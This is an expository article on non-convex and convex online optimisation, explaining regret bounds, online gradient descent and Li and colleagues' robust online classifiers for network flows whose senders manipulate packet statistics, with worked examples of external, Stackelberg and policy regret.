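# Non-convex online optimisation and the robustness of neural-network classifiers to manipulation

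## The game between an online classifier and a manipulating data generator

An online classifier labels data as they arrive and keeps updating its model, whereas an ordinary classifier learns once from a fixed collection of examples. The theory of online learning assumes very little about where the data come from. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) treats the problem as a game in which an adversary may pick the data to make the learner do badly, and still derives guarantees for the learner. Most of these guarantees belong to online convex optimisation, which requires the learner's loss to be a convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) function of the model's parameters. Linear classifiers with standard losses meet this requirement, but neural networks generally do not. Non-convex online optimisation studies which guarantees are still possible without convexity.

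Manipulation becomes a pressing problem when the people who send the data gain from a wrong label. *Robust Online Learning against Malicious Manipulation and Feedback Delay* (Li, Liang and Tizghadam, 2021) uses network traffic as its example. A network operator has to decide which flows (the streams of packets in individual connections) need fast delivery and which can wait. Encryption hides the contents of the packets, so the classifier works from statistics such as packet lengths, the gaps between packets and the duration of the connection. Li and colleagues took 100 such features from 377,526 recorded flows and sorted the applications behind them into four priority classes, with multimedia, games and interactive sessions near the top and mail at the bottom.

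They chose those features because a sender can change them. An application that changes the size or spacing of its packets may pass for a video call and get more bandwidth, or may get past a block. In an earlier experiment without online updating, Li, Liang and Tizghadam (2020), in *Robust Network Flow Classification against Malicious Feature Manipulation*, found that the error rate of a linear classifier trained without accounting for manipulation rose from 0.13 to 0.675 once senders altered their flows' features in response to it. They computed the altered flows from their own model of a self-interested sender, so the increase shows how much manipulation could raise the error rate under that model, not what real attackers do.

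### One round of the game

Each round t runs in the same order:

1. The classifier commits to a model.
2. A sample arrives from a generator, meaning whoever sends it. The sample has true features x and a true class. An honest generator sends x, and a malicious one sends altered features x̂.
3. The classifier sees only the features that the generator sent, and predicts a label from them.
4. After a delay of τ rounds, the classifier receives the true label and uses it to update the model.

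The last step is delayed by the way an operator obtains true labels. They can come from deep packet inspection, which examines the packets themselves, or from a slower, more powerful classifier on a remote server. Neither keeps pace with live traffic. BlindBox, for example, an inspection system for encrypted connections, needs minutes to set up each new connection. The fast classifier therefore has to label many flows before it receives the true label of the first one.

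The 2021 paper uses a linear classifier. It has a weight matrix A with one column per class, scores each class by the dot product of the features with that class's column, and outputs the class with the highest score.

### What the generator gains and pays

A malicious generator prefers some labels to others, but altering a flow costs it something. Hardware that rewrites packets at full network speed is expensive, and software that does so has to keep reading from and writing to memory, which often slows down the very flow that the sender hoped to speed up. Li and colleagues represent the generator's preferences by a list of weights b, one per class, and its manipulation cost by the squared distance between the true and the altered features. The generator then chooses x̂ to minimise

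b·(scores at x̂) + γ‖x̂ − x‖²,

where γ sets how expensive manipulation is (0.8 by default in their experiments). The minimiser is the generator's best response: the altered features that give it the most benefit after the cost of altering them. Setting the derivative to zero gives Ab + 2γ(x̂ − x) = 0, and hence

x̂ = x − Ab/(2γ).

Against a linear classifier, the shift does not depend on x, so all malicious generators with the same preferences and costs move their features by the same amount in the same direction. Halving the cost of manipulation doubles the shift.

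For example, suppose each flow has one feature x, its score is w·x, and the classifier gives it priority whenever the score is positive. The generator wants a high score, so its best response is x̂ = x + w/(2γ). If w = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, a flow with true feature −0.5 would score −0.25 and get ordinary service. The generator's best response is to raise the feature by 1, to 0.5, where the flow scores 0.25 and gets priority. The change raises the score by 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.25, so the generator has a net gain of 0.25.

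This model of the generator is crude in two respects. The generator's objective depends on the score rather than the label, so it alters even a flow that already has priority to raise its score further. The squared distance also assumes that a sender can adjust each feature independently, but in a real flow, changing the length of the longest packet also changes the average length. Li and colleagues describe their cost formula as an approximation for this kind of reason, and they suggest future work on a cost that reflects how the features are extracted.

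How well a generator can respond also depends on which model it has seen. It may have to infer the model by watching past classifications and training a copy, which takes time. Li and colleagues write ξ for this observation delay. In round t, the generator knows the models up to round t − ξ and responds to the latest of them. A generator with ξ = 0 is clairvoyant. It knows the current round's model before it chooses its features, which is the worst case for the classifier. A generator with ξ above zero is non-clairvoyant and responds to an older model. In the one-feature case, suppose w was 0 in the previous round. A generator that lags one round behind would change nothing, because that is the best response to w = 0, and its flow would get ordinary service after all.

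The two delays apply at the same time. If ξ = τ = 10, then in round 100 the classifier uses its hundredth model, a malicious generator responds to the ninetieth, and the classifier receives the true label of the flow from round 90.

### Evasion and poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes evasion, in which an attacker feeds misleading inputs to a deployed model, from poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Li and colleagues class their generators under evasion.

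Evasion and poisoning are harder to distinguish online than offline, because the classifier later trains on every altered sample it receives. In this game they differ because the classifier eventually learns the true class of every flow, including the manipulated ones, whereas an attacker who poisons the labels also corrupts that feedback. Access to true labels is a substantial assumption, and a guarantee about performance on false labels would be of little use to an operator.

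### Loss and convexity

To learn from feedback, the classifier needs a number for how bad each prediction was. The obvious choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. But that count stays flat under most small changes of the weights and then jumps, so it gives no hint of which way to adjust them. Learners therefore minimise a surrogate loss in its place. The hinge loss, one of the two that Li and colleagues use, compares the score of the true class k* with the score of every other class k and adds up

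max(0, 1 + score(k) − score(k*)).

Suppose the four classes score 2, 1.5, 0 and −1, and the first class is the true one. The predicted label is right, but the hinge loss is 0.5, because the true class leads the second by only 0.5 and the loss is zero only when the lead is at least 1. If the second class were the true one, the predicted label would be wrong and the loss would be 1.5. The loss is at least 1 whenever the predicted label is wrong, so the total hinge loss is never smaller than the number of mistakes.

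A loss f is convex if, between any two parameter settings u and v, it never rises above the straight line joining its values there:

f(λu + (1 − λ)v) ≤ λf(u) + (1 − λ)f(v) for every λ between 0 and 1.

For a linear classifier with fixed features, the hinge loss is convex in the weights because the scores are linear in the weights and the maximum of two linear functions is convex.

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent steps the opposite way. At the corner of the hinge, where the slope is not unique, any slope between those on the two sides will do. The tangent to a convex loss lies on or below the entire graph, so the tangent at the current weights gives a lower bound on the loss at all other weights. When the loss is not convex, the gradient is informative only near the current weights.

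### Regret

No learner can promise a small total loss when an adversary chooses the data. The theory instead compares the learner with a fixed model, the comparator. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, defines regret as the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed decision in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σ ℓₜ(wₜ) − min over w of Σ ℓₜ(w),

where ℓₜ is the loss function of round t, wₜ is the learner's choice in that round, and both sums run over rounds 1 to T. For the comparison to make sense, Hazan adds, the losses must stay within limits, since otherwise the learner might never recover from its first mistake, and the set of available models needs limits too.

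This example again uses the one-feature classifier, with w restricted to the range from −1 to 1. The learner starts at w = 0, takes gradient steps of size 0.5 and, for simplicity, receives true labels immediately. With y = 1 for a priority flow and y = −1 for an ordinary one, the hinge loss becomes max(0, 1 − y·w·x). The clairvoyant generator described above produces the second flow.

| Round | Learner's w | True feature | Feature sent | True class | Learner's loss | Loss of fixed w = 1 |
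|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | priority | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | ordinary | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | priority | 0.75 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 3 | 1.5 |

In round 1 the loss has slope −1, so the learner raises w to 0.5. In round 2 the slope is 0.5, so w falls to 0.25. Over the three rounds, a fixed w would have lost (1 − w) + (1 + 0.5w) + (1 − w) = 3 − 1.5w, which is smallest at w = 1. The regret is the learner's total loss of 3 minus the comparator's 1.5, which is 1.5, or 0.5 a round. This calculation evaluates the comparator on the features the generators actually sent. The second generator would have sent something else if it had faced w = 1, and other definitions of regret account for that.

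Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If a learner's regret never exceeds 10√T, its average loss per round exceeds the comparator's by at most 1 after 100 rounds, 0.1 after 10,000 and 0.01 after a million. Li and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows like √T for their linear classifier. Some games allow much slower growth. In Orabona's opening example, a player tries to guess a number between 0 and 1 in each round, and the loss is the squared error. Guessing the average of all past numbers keeps the regret below 4 + 4 ln T, or about 0.03 per round after 1,000 rounds, even if the adversary picks each number after seeing the guess.

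Sublinear regret guarantees that the learner's average loss will approach, or fall below, that of the best fixed model, but not that the best model's loss is low. Suppose manipulation is so easy that every ordinary flow arrives with the same feature x as a priority flow, and that the two types alternate. For any fixed weight w in the allowed range, with x at most 1 in size, the two hinge losses are 1 − wx and 1 + wx, so the average loss is 1, and half the flows are misclassified. A learner with zero regret has the same average loss. The guarantee is only as good as the best model in the class, which is one reason to want a richer class.

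### Neural networks and the open question

A neural network replaces the single weighted sum of a linear classifier with layers of them. In a two-layer network with ReLU (rectified linear) units, each unit computes a weighted sum z of the features and outputs max{0, z}. The second layer then adds up these outputs with weights of its own:

N(x) = v₁·max{0, w₁·x + c₁} + … + vₘ·max{0, wₘ·x + cₘ}.

Each unit contributes only beyond its own threshold, which lets the network draw boundaries that a linear classifier cannot. Suppose that very short and very long packets both indicate priority traffic and medium ones do not. If x is packet length, rescaled so that 0 is the middle, then max{0, x − 1} + max{0, −x − 1} is positive exactly when x < −1 or x > 1, which no single weight on x can achieve.

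As a halfway option, Li and colleagues mention passing the features through a fixed non-linear transformation and training a linear classifier on the result. The loss then stays convex in the trained weights. A neural network also learns the transformation, so its output depends on products of weights from successive layers, and the loss is generally no longer convex.

A classifier that fits its data better is not necessarily harder to manipulate. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) describes a setting with d features in which some two-layer ReLU network withstands input changes of size around √d, but gradient training finds a different network whose output changes sign under much smaller changes. Training on altered samples can help in practice. *PANTS* (2024) generates realistic altered traffic that fools classifiers, and adding this traffic to the training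 process improved the classifiers' measured robustness by 52.7% without loss of accuracy. But this figure covers only the attacks that were tested. Orabona makes the general point that fixed datasets are not adversarial, and cites Adam, a popular training algorithm that turned out to fail on particular sequences of losses. A regret bound, by contrast, holds for every sequence of losses that satisfies its assumptions.

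In the conclusion of the journal version of the paper, which appeared in August 2021, Li and colleagues ask whether a more complex non-linear classifier, such as a neural network, could classify traffic more accurately. They add that the optimisation would no longer be convex, so a similar guarantee against malicious generators may need techniques other than online convex optimisation. The conference version, *Robust Online Learning against Malicious Manipulation with Application to Network Flow Classification* (Li, Liang and Tizghadam, 2021), contains the same game but does not raise this question. More recent work has extended the game in other directions. *Robust Decentralized Online Learning against Targeted and Untargeted Malicious Data Feature Manipulation* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves sublinear regret for several cooperating classifiers, including against generators that aim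 only to cause errors.

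## How convexity protects a linear classifier

Li and colleagues obtain their regret bound from online gradient descent, which Zinkevich introduced in 2003 for online convex optimisation in general. The algorithm has no special defence against manipulation. After each round, the learner moves its weights a small step against the gradient of the loss it has just incurred. The proof that this keeps regret low is a few lines long, and only one line requires the loss to be convex.

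Orabona gives a sequence of losses that defeats follow the leader, the strategy of playing in each round the model that would have done best on all the data so far. For the one-feature classifier with weight w between −1 and 1, the sequence starts with a priority flow whose feature is 0.5. After that, the feature is always 1, and the true class alternates between ordinary and priority. The best weight on past data is 1 before every ordinary flow and −1 before every priority flow, so follow the leader has a hinge loss of 2 in every round after the first. A fixed weight of 0 loses only 1 a round. Gradient descent with step size 0.2, starting from 0, alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 after the first round and loses 1.1 a round. If both learners start at 0, then after 100 rounds follow the leader has lost 99 more than the fixed weight, and gradient descent has lost 9.9 more.

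### The proof, line by line

Suppose the allowed weights form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let D be the largest distance between two allowed weights, and let G be an upper limit on the length of any gradient. Write gₜ for the gradient of the loss ℓₜ at the learner's weights wₜ, and η for the step size. The update is

wₜ₊₁ = Π(wₜ − ηgₜ),

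where Π stands for projection: if the step leads outside the allowed set, the learner moves to the nearest allowed point. Let w* be the comparator. The proof follows the squared distance between the learner's weights and w*.

1. Projection never takes a point further from any allowed point, so ‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − ηgₜ − w*‖².
2. The right-hand side multiplies out to ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − w*) + η²‖gₜ‖².
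3. Solving for the middle term gives gₜ·(wₜ − w*) ≤ (‖wₜ − w*‖² − ‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖²)/(2η) + (η/2)‖gₜ‖².
4. In the sum over all T rounds, every squared distance except the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. The first is at most D², and dropping the last only weakens the bound. Hence Σ gₜ·(wₜ − w*) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.
5. The right-hand side is smallest at η = D/(G√T), where it equals DG√T.
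6. Because ℓₜ is convex, ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(w*) ≤ gₜ·(wₜ − w*). Summing over the rounds gives Regret(T) ≤ DG√T.

Steps 1 to 5 hold for any vectors gₜ of length at most G, including the gradients of a neural network or random numbers. Only step 6 connects these vectors with the losses. It holds because the tangent to a convex loss never rises above the graph, so the loss at wₜ exceeds the loss at w* by at most the amount the tangent at wₜ predicts. For a priority flow with feature 2 and a learner at w = 0, the hinge loss is 1 and its slope is −2, so the tangent predicts a loss of −1 at w = 1. The actual loss there is 0, so the learner's loss is 1 higher than at w = 1, but the proof uses the tangent's difference of 2.

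Orabona notes that this inequality is the only property of gradients that the proof uses, and proves a converse. A function is convex on a convex set if, at every point of the set, some line or plane touches the function's graph and never rises above it anywhere on the set. A loss that is not convex must therefore violate the inequality somewhere, although a particular run of the algorithm might never reach those points. Step 1 also needs the set of allowed weights to be convex, which is easy to arrange for any model, for example by capping the overall size of the weights.

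In the three-round example from the game above, the learner's weights were 0, 0.5 and 0.25, its gradients were −1, 0.5 and −1, and the comparator was w* = 1. The products gₜ·(wₜ − w*) are 1, −0.25 and 0.75, which add up to the regret of 1.5. The bound from steps 3 and 4, keeping the last distance, is (1² − 0.25²)/(2 × 0.5) + 0.25 × (1 + 0.25 + 1), which is also 1.5. The bound equals the regret because each hinge loss was a straight line over the allowed weights and the learner never had to project. The simplified bound DG√T, with D = 2 and G = 1, is about 3.5.

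The step size in the proof depends on T, which a learner may not know in advance. Hazan instead uses a step of D/(G√t) in round t, which keeps regret to at most 1.5 DG√T for every T at once. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. In Orabona's proof of the lower bound, an adversary flips a fair coin in each round to decide which way a linear loss slopes along the line between the two allowed points that are furthest apart. No learner can predict the coin, but after T flips the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √T, so one of the two endpoints is better in hindsight. Every deterministic learner has regret of at least 0.35 DG√T on some such sequence.

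### An adversary who sees the weights first

A clairvoyant generator sees wₜ before choosing its features, which affect the loss ℓₜ. The proof still holds because it does not require the adversary to fix ℓₜ before the learner chooses wₜ. The learner computes wₜ from earlier gradients, and gₜ is whatever gradient then results.

Pedramfar and Aggarwal (2024), in *A Generalized Approach to Online Convex Optimization*, state as a theorem that a deterministic algorithm has the same worst-case regret against an oblivious adversary, which fixes all losses before the game starts, as against a fully adaptive one, which sees the learner's current choice first. Online gradient descent is deterministic, so the result applies to it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains that anyone who knows a deterministic algorithm can work out all its moves in advance, so watching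 it play provides no new information. An oblivious adversary could simulate the learner's entire game against an adaptive adversary, then use the same losses in the real game. The learner would make the same moves and have the same regret.

Without convexity, a deterministic learner may have no defence against such an adversary. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) illustrates this with a loss that counts errors. The adversary knows the learner's rule, so it can make the true label the opposite of each prediction, and the learner is wrong in all T rounds. Either always answering "priority" or always answering "ordinary" would have been wrong at most T/2 times, so the learner's regret is at least T/2. A learner that tosses a coin in each round, after the adversary has committed to a label, is wrong only half the time on average.

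Under a convex loss, a learner can average its options instead of choosing among them at random, and so get the protection of randomness while playing a single, fully visible model. For example, the weight w = 0 has a hinge loss no greater than the expected loss of a coin toss between w = 1 and w = −1, whatever the flow turns out to be. This follows from Jensen's inequality: a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function.

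### Delayed labels and ROLC-NC

In Li and colleagues' game, the true label of a flow arrives τ rounds late, so the learner cannot yet compute the gradient of the loss it has just incurred. Their algorithm ROLC-NC (robust online classification with non-clairvoyant malicious data generators) uses the most recent gradient available. It keeps its initial weight matrix through round τ + 1. In each round t after τ, it receives the label from round t − τ, computes the gradient gₜ₋τ at the weights it used back then, and applies this old gradient to its current weights:

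Aₜ₊₁ = Π(Aₜ − ηgₜ₋τ).

The learner minimises the surrogate loss plus a small multiple of the sum of squared weights, a standard penalty that discourages overfitting and keeps the total convex. The algorithm requires no information about which flows were malicious, what the generators want, or how quickly they observe the model.

Li and colleagues prove that if this cost is convex in the weights for the features that arrived, then

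Regret(T) ≤ 2QZ√(1 + 4τ)·√T.

Here Z is the largest allowed size of the weight matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the weights move by a distance δ, the cost changes by at most Qδ, so no gradient is longer than Q. The step size is η = Z/(Q√((¼ + τ)T)). With no delay, the bound reduces to 2QZ√T, which equals DG√T because two matrices of size at most Z are at most 2Z apart.

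Delay adds one term to the proof. The gradient from round t − τ describes the loss at that round's weights, but the learner applies it to weights that have since moved. Each step moves the weights by at most ηQ, so over τ rounds they move by at most τηQ, and the mismatch adds at most τηQ² to the bound in each round. Li and colleagues add 2τηQ² instead, because they bound each gradient step and the projection that corrects it separately. Bounding the two together would replace 1 + 4τ with 1 + 2τ.

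With Q = Z = 1, τ = 10 and T = 100,000, Li and colleagues' bound is 2 × √41 × √100,000, which is about 4,050 in total, or 0.04 a round. Without delay, it would be about 632, or 0.006 a round. The tighter treatment of the delay gives about 2,900.

However, Q = 1 is optimistic. With four classes, the gradient of the hinge loss can be √12, or about 3.5, times as long as the received feature vector, and a generator can lengthen that vector. Under the default preferences and manipulation cost in Li and colleagues' experiments, a best response to weights of size 1 can shift the features by up to 5.8. If the true features have length at most 1, Q could be as high as about 24, and the bound would be 0.96 per round, compared with a hinge loss of 3 for a classifier whose weights are all zero. At this horizon, the theorem is more informative about how regret grows than about how large it is.

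Li and colleagues also allow the delay to vary from flow to flow. In each round, their variant ROLC-NC-D applies the gradients for all the labels that arrive in that round together. If all but a fixed number of labels arrive before the end, its regret is at most 2QZ√(τₘₐₓT + 4S) plus a constant, where τₘₐₓ is the longest delay and S is the sum of all delays. For the example above, with delays that range from 0 to 20 and average 10, the formula gives about 4,900.

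### Whether the proof needs a non-clairvoyant generator

Li and colleagues state the theorem for generators that observe the model after a delay (ξ > 0). They write that ROLC-NC can also run against clairvoyant generators, but that guaranteeing sublinear regret then requires more information. However, ξ does not appear in their proof, which relies on the limit Q and on the convexity of both the set of weights and the cost for the features that arrived. Once a flow has arrived, its features are fixed, and the cost is a convex function of the weights whether the generator computed them from the current model, from an old one or without any model.

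The bound therefore covers clairvoyant generators too, as long as the comparator is scored on the recorded features. Li and colleagues define regret this way, using an offline benchmark with access to the entire sequence of features as sent. Pedramfar and Aggarwal's theorem would lead one to expect the bound to extend to these generators, since ROLC-NC is deterministic once it has picked its starting weights. A harder comparison lets the generators respond to the comparator as they would have if the operator had deployed it, and this requires more information. Li and colleagues' theorem for ROLC-C, their algorithm for clairvoyant generators, addresses that comparison. ROLC-C requires the generators' cost function and, after the delay, information on which flows were malicious.

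### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested the algorithms on the recorded flows described earlier. Each run had 100,000 rounds. They drew a flow at random in each round and replaced its features with the best response to the model in half of the rounds. The default label delay was 10 rounds. They used either the hinge loss or the cross-entropy loss, both of which are convex in the weights. The cross-entropy loss turns the four scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class.

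The table gives steady-state accuracies. Li and colleagues also report the F1 score, which penalises neglect of rare classes more than accuracy does, and it equalled the accuracy in these cases.

| Algorithm | Label delay | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROLC-NC | 10 | 0.91 | above 0.9 |
| ROLC-C | 10 | 0.93 | above 0.9 |
| ROLC-NC-D | random, 0 to 20 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| ROLC-C-D | random, 0 to 20 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

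With the hinge loss, ROLC-NC reached 0.91 against both clairvoyant generators and generators that lagged ten rounds behind. This fits the reading of the proof above. It may also be because a model in its steady state hardly changes in ten rounds, so an attacker loses little by seeing an old one. The algorithms settled after about 15,000 rounds with the hinge loss, while ROLC-NC needed about 30,000 with cross-entropy. Each round took less than 10 milliseconds to compute.

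For comparison, Li and colleagues trained one fixed linear classifier on the true features and labels of the whole sequence. Its accuracy on unaltered flows was about 0.93, so ROLC-C came within about a percentage point of a classifier that had seen all the data and faced no attack. They then tested the fixed classifier on a mixture in which half of the flows were best responses to it. It did worse than the online algorithms, and when manipulation was easy (γ of 0.4 or less) it misclassified nearly all the altered flows. Since the other half of the flows were unaltered, its overall accuracy at those values of γ must have been a little under one half.

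Li and colleagues varied the cost parameter γ from 0.05 to 1.6. With the same weights, the features would shift 32 times as far at the lowest γ as at the highest. Raising the cost of manipulation improved the accuracy of both the online algorithms and the attacked offline classifier.

Longer delays did less harm than the theorem allows for. The regret bound at τ = 100 is about three times the bound at τ = 10, but with the hinge loss, accuracy stayed stable up to a delay of 100 rounds, at about 0.90 for ROLC-NC and 0.92 for ROLC-C. This is probably because the experimenters drew flows at random from a fixed collection, so a gradient from 100 rounds ago was about as informative as a fresh one. An adversary who controlled the order of the flows could exploit the delay. At delays of 200 rounds or more, accuracy fell and ROLC-NC did slightly better than ROLC-C. With cross-entropy, accuracy was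 lower at short delays but less sensitive to long ones, staying above 0.88.

The attacks were all simulated. Every generator followed the best-response formula, with squared-distance costs and the same preferences, and ROLC-C had the exact formula that produced the attacks. It is unknown how much of its two-point advantage would remain if it assumed the wrong costs for the generators. Li and colleagues mention further runs with different preferences, observation delays and shares of honest flows, but left the results out of the conference paper for lack of space. They did not check whether a real application could produce packets with the altered statistics. They also tested only linear classifiers, so the results do not show how a neural network would perform under the same update rule.

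### When the feedback itself is wrong

ROLC-NC's guarantee assumes that every label is eventually correct. If the slower classifier that supplies the labels makes mistakes, or someone tampers with it, the learner uses a wrong gradient g̃ₜ instead of the true gₜ. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) studies this kind of corruption without assuming anything about its cause.

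A short calculation of theirs covers weights from a bounded set, as in Li and colleagues' game. Suppose each wrong gradient differs from the true one by at most G, and let k be the sum of all these differences divided by G. By convexity, regret is at most Σ gₜ·(wₜ − w*), which splits into

Σ g̃ₜ·(wₜ − w*) + Σ (gₜ − g̃ₜ)·(wₜ − w*).

The first sum grows only as √T, because steps 1 to 5 of the proof hold for any vectors of limited length, including wrong gradients. The second sum is at most kGD, where k is the number of corrupted rounds, because wₜ and w* are never more than D apart. Plain gradient descent therefore tolerates small corruptions. For errors of any size, Zhang and Cutkosky cite a 2021 algorithm by van Erven and colleagues with regret of order DG(√T + k).

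The penalty does not dominate the regret as long as k is below about √T. In a run of 100,000 rounds, that is 316 rounds, or 0.3% of the labels. If 5% of the labels were wrong, k would grow in proportion to T, and the average regret would no longer be guaranteed to approach zero. Zhang and Cutkosky prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can remove this dependence. Li and colleagues' learner can cope with manipulation in half of all rounds only because altered features do not count as corruption. The learner is meant to do well on the features that arrive, and the true label gives it the right gradient for them.

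The limit on the size of the weights also matters. Algorithms for unbounded weights must be able to move far quickly, so a few wrong gradients can send them far in the wrong direction. In one of Zhang and Cutkosky's simulations, the loss was |w − 1| in all 400 rounds, and reversing 20 consecutive gradients drove a standard algorithm of this kind away from the minimum at w = 1 exponentially fast. To counter this, they shorten any gradient longer than G and add a penalty on large weights. If the learner knows G, the regret is then of order ‖w*‖G(√T + k), up to logarithmic factors. *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Functions with Adversarial Errors* (2025) reports a similar weakness in the offline problem of minimising one fixed convex function. The classical method can do arbitrarily badly when an adversary corrupts the gradients, and the paper derives a replacement whose worst case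 is close to the best possible.

Two papers obtain bounds that do not grow with T for a more structured problem, online inverse linear optimisation, in which the learner infers a hidden linear objective from someone else's choices. In *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026), corruption means the number of rounds in which the observed choice was not optimal, and the learner does not need to know this number. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026) gives a bound of 14dR + 6C, where d is the dimension, R the scale of the problem and C the total corruption. In this paper, a round counts as corrupted if the hidden objective ranks the observed choice below the learner's recommendation, and the learner has to know an upper limit on C. A classifier that had to infer its generators' preferences, which ROLC-C takes as given,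 would face a related but harder problem, because it receives the altered features and not the true ones the generator started from.

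## Regret when data react to the model

ROLC-NC's bound evaluates the comparator on the features that arrived, but the generators would have sent different features if they had been responding to the comparator. A model can therefore perform much better on the recorded data than it would have in use.

Suppose an operator gives priority to every flow whose score is at or above a threshold. An honest flow that deserves priority has a score of 0.7. An undeserving flow has a true score of 0.4, but its generator can raise the score by up to 0.2. The generator raises it only if doing so gets the flow priority, and by no more than necessary. When the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, the generator raises the score to 0.5 and the flow gets priority. The recorded scores are 0.7 and 0.5, so a threshold of 0.51 appears to classify both flows correctly. But if the operator had used 0.51, the generator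 would have raised the score to 0.51 and the flow would still have received priority.

| Fixed threshold | Errors on the recorded scores | Errors if the generators had faced it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Only thresholds above 0.6 and up to 0.7 work in use. Suppose the two flows keep returning, and after each mistake the operator raises the threshold by a hundredth, which is always enough to fit the recorded data. The operator then makes 11 mistakes before reaching 0.61, the first threshold that works. With steps of a thousandth, the operator would make 101 mistakes before reaching one that works.

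### External, Stackelberg and policy regret

Write x̂ₜ(w) for the features that the generator of round t sends in response to model w, and ℓₜ(w, x̂) for the loss of model w on features x̂ in that round. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, distinguish two kinds of regret:

External regret = Σ ℓₜ(wₜ, x̂ₜ(wₜ)) − min over w of Σ ℓₜ(w, x̂ₜ(wₜ))

Stackelberg regret = Σ ℓₜ(wₜ, x̂ₜ(wₜ)) − min over w of Σ ℓₜ(w, x̂ₜ(w))

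The learner's own loss is the same in external regret and Stackelberg regret. The comparator's loss is computed on the recorded features in external regret, and on the features that generators would have sent in response to the comparator in Stackelberg regret. Stackelberg regret is named after Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds.

In the threshold example, an operator who always uses 0.5 makes one error per pair of flows. If the only alternative is 0.51, the external regret is 1 per pair, because 0.51 makes no errors on the recorded scores. But the Stackelberg regret is 0, because 0.51 would have done no better once the data reacted to it. If 0.65 is also available, both regrets are 1 per pair.

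Policy regret extends the idea to opponents that react to earlier moves as well. Let fₜ(w₁, …, wₜ) be the loss in round t after the learner has played the models w₁ to wₜ. Then

Policy regret = Σ fₜ(w₁, …, wₜ) − min over w of Σ fₜ(w, …, w),

so the comparator is a model that the learner would have used from the first round on. Suppose the second generator lags one round behind. An operator who raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.51 catches it once, because it still sends 0.5. In the next round it sends 0.51. External regret credits the threshold of 0.51 with a success in every round where the generator sent 0.5, whereas policy regret asks what would have happened under a constant 0.51. For Li and colleagues' generators, policy regret and Stackelberg regret differ only in the first ξ rounds, since after that a constant model is also the model to which every generator responds.

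Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret because they found the usual definition hard to interpret when the adversary adapts. A learner can keep its ordinary regret low by raising the losses of the options it is compared with. If some move always makes the adversary assign the maximum loss to every option in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating this move incurs the maximum loss in every round after the first but has almost no regret.

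Their "standard regret" changes only the learner's current move and keeps its past moves fixed. If the generator lags behind, this is external regret, because the features depend only on older models. If the generator is clairvoyant, it is Stackelberg regret, because the features change with the current model. A bound on "regret against an adaptive adversary" can therefore refer to either kind, depending on what the loss function includes.

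### When the two goals conflict

Chen and colleagues prove that, in some problems, no learner can have both low external regret and low Stackelberg regret. In their example, the learner chooses between classifier h, which gives priority when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and classifier h′, which does so when 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.25 ≥ 0. Every generator wants priority and can move its features by a distance of at most 0.1. Flows arrive at random from four types, and the last two columns give the shortest move that wins priority, if there is one.

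| Share of flows | Deserves priority | True features | Sent in response to h | Sent in response to h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.42, 0.46) |
| 15% | no | (0.6, 0.6) | unchanged | (0.62, 0.56) |
| 5% | yes | (0.8, 0.9) | unchanged | unchanged |
| 75% | yes | (0.65, 0.3) | (0.675, 0.325) | unchanged |

These moves lead to the following error rates:

| Classifier | On responses to h | On responses to h′ |
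|---|---|---|
| h | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| h′ | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The error rate is 0.20 when h is in use and 0.25 when h′ is in use, so h is the better classifier. But on the data recorded while h is in use, h′ has an error rate of only 0.05, because the undeserving generators had no reason to satisfy h′.

Each round in which the learner plays h therefore adds 0.15 to its expected external regret against h′, and each round with h′ adds nothing. To keep external regret sublinear, the learner has to play h′ in all but a vanishing share of rounds. But each round with h′ adds 0.05 to its Stackelberg regret, so no mixture of the two keeps both regrets small. Over 100,000 rounds, a learner that always plays h has an external regret of 15,000, and one that always plays h′ has a Stackelberg regret of 5,000.

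The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are typical. In the threshold example, the goals don't conflict once 0.65 is available, since that threshold is perfect by either measure. Where the goals do conflict, an operator should prefer low Stackelberg regret, because its comparator is a result the operator could have had, while h′ could never have achieved its error rate of 0.05 in use.

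### Opponents with a limited memory

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary whose losses depend only on the learner's first move. The adversary picks an option that the learner has a positive probability p of choosing in round 1. If the learner chooses it, every later loss is 1. Otherwise every loss is 0. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is about pT, but it would have lost nothing by playing any other option from the start. Its standard regret is zero, because all options have the same loss within each round.

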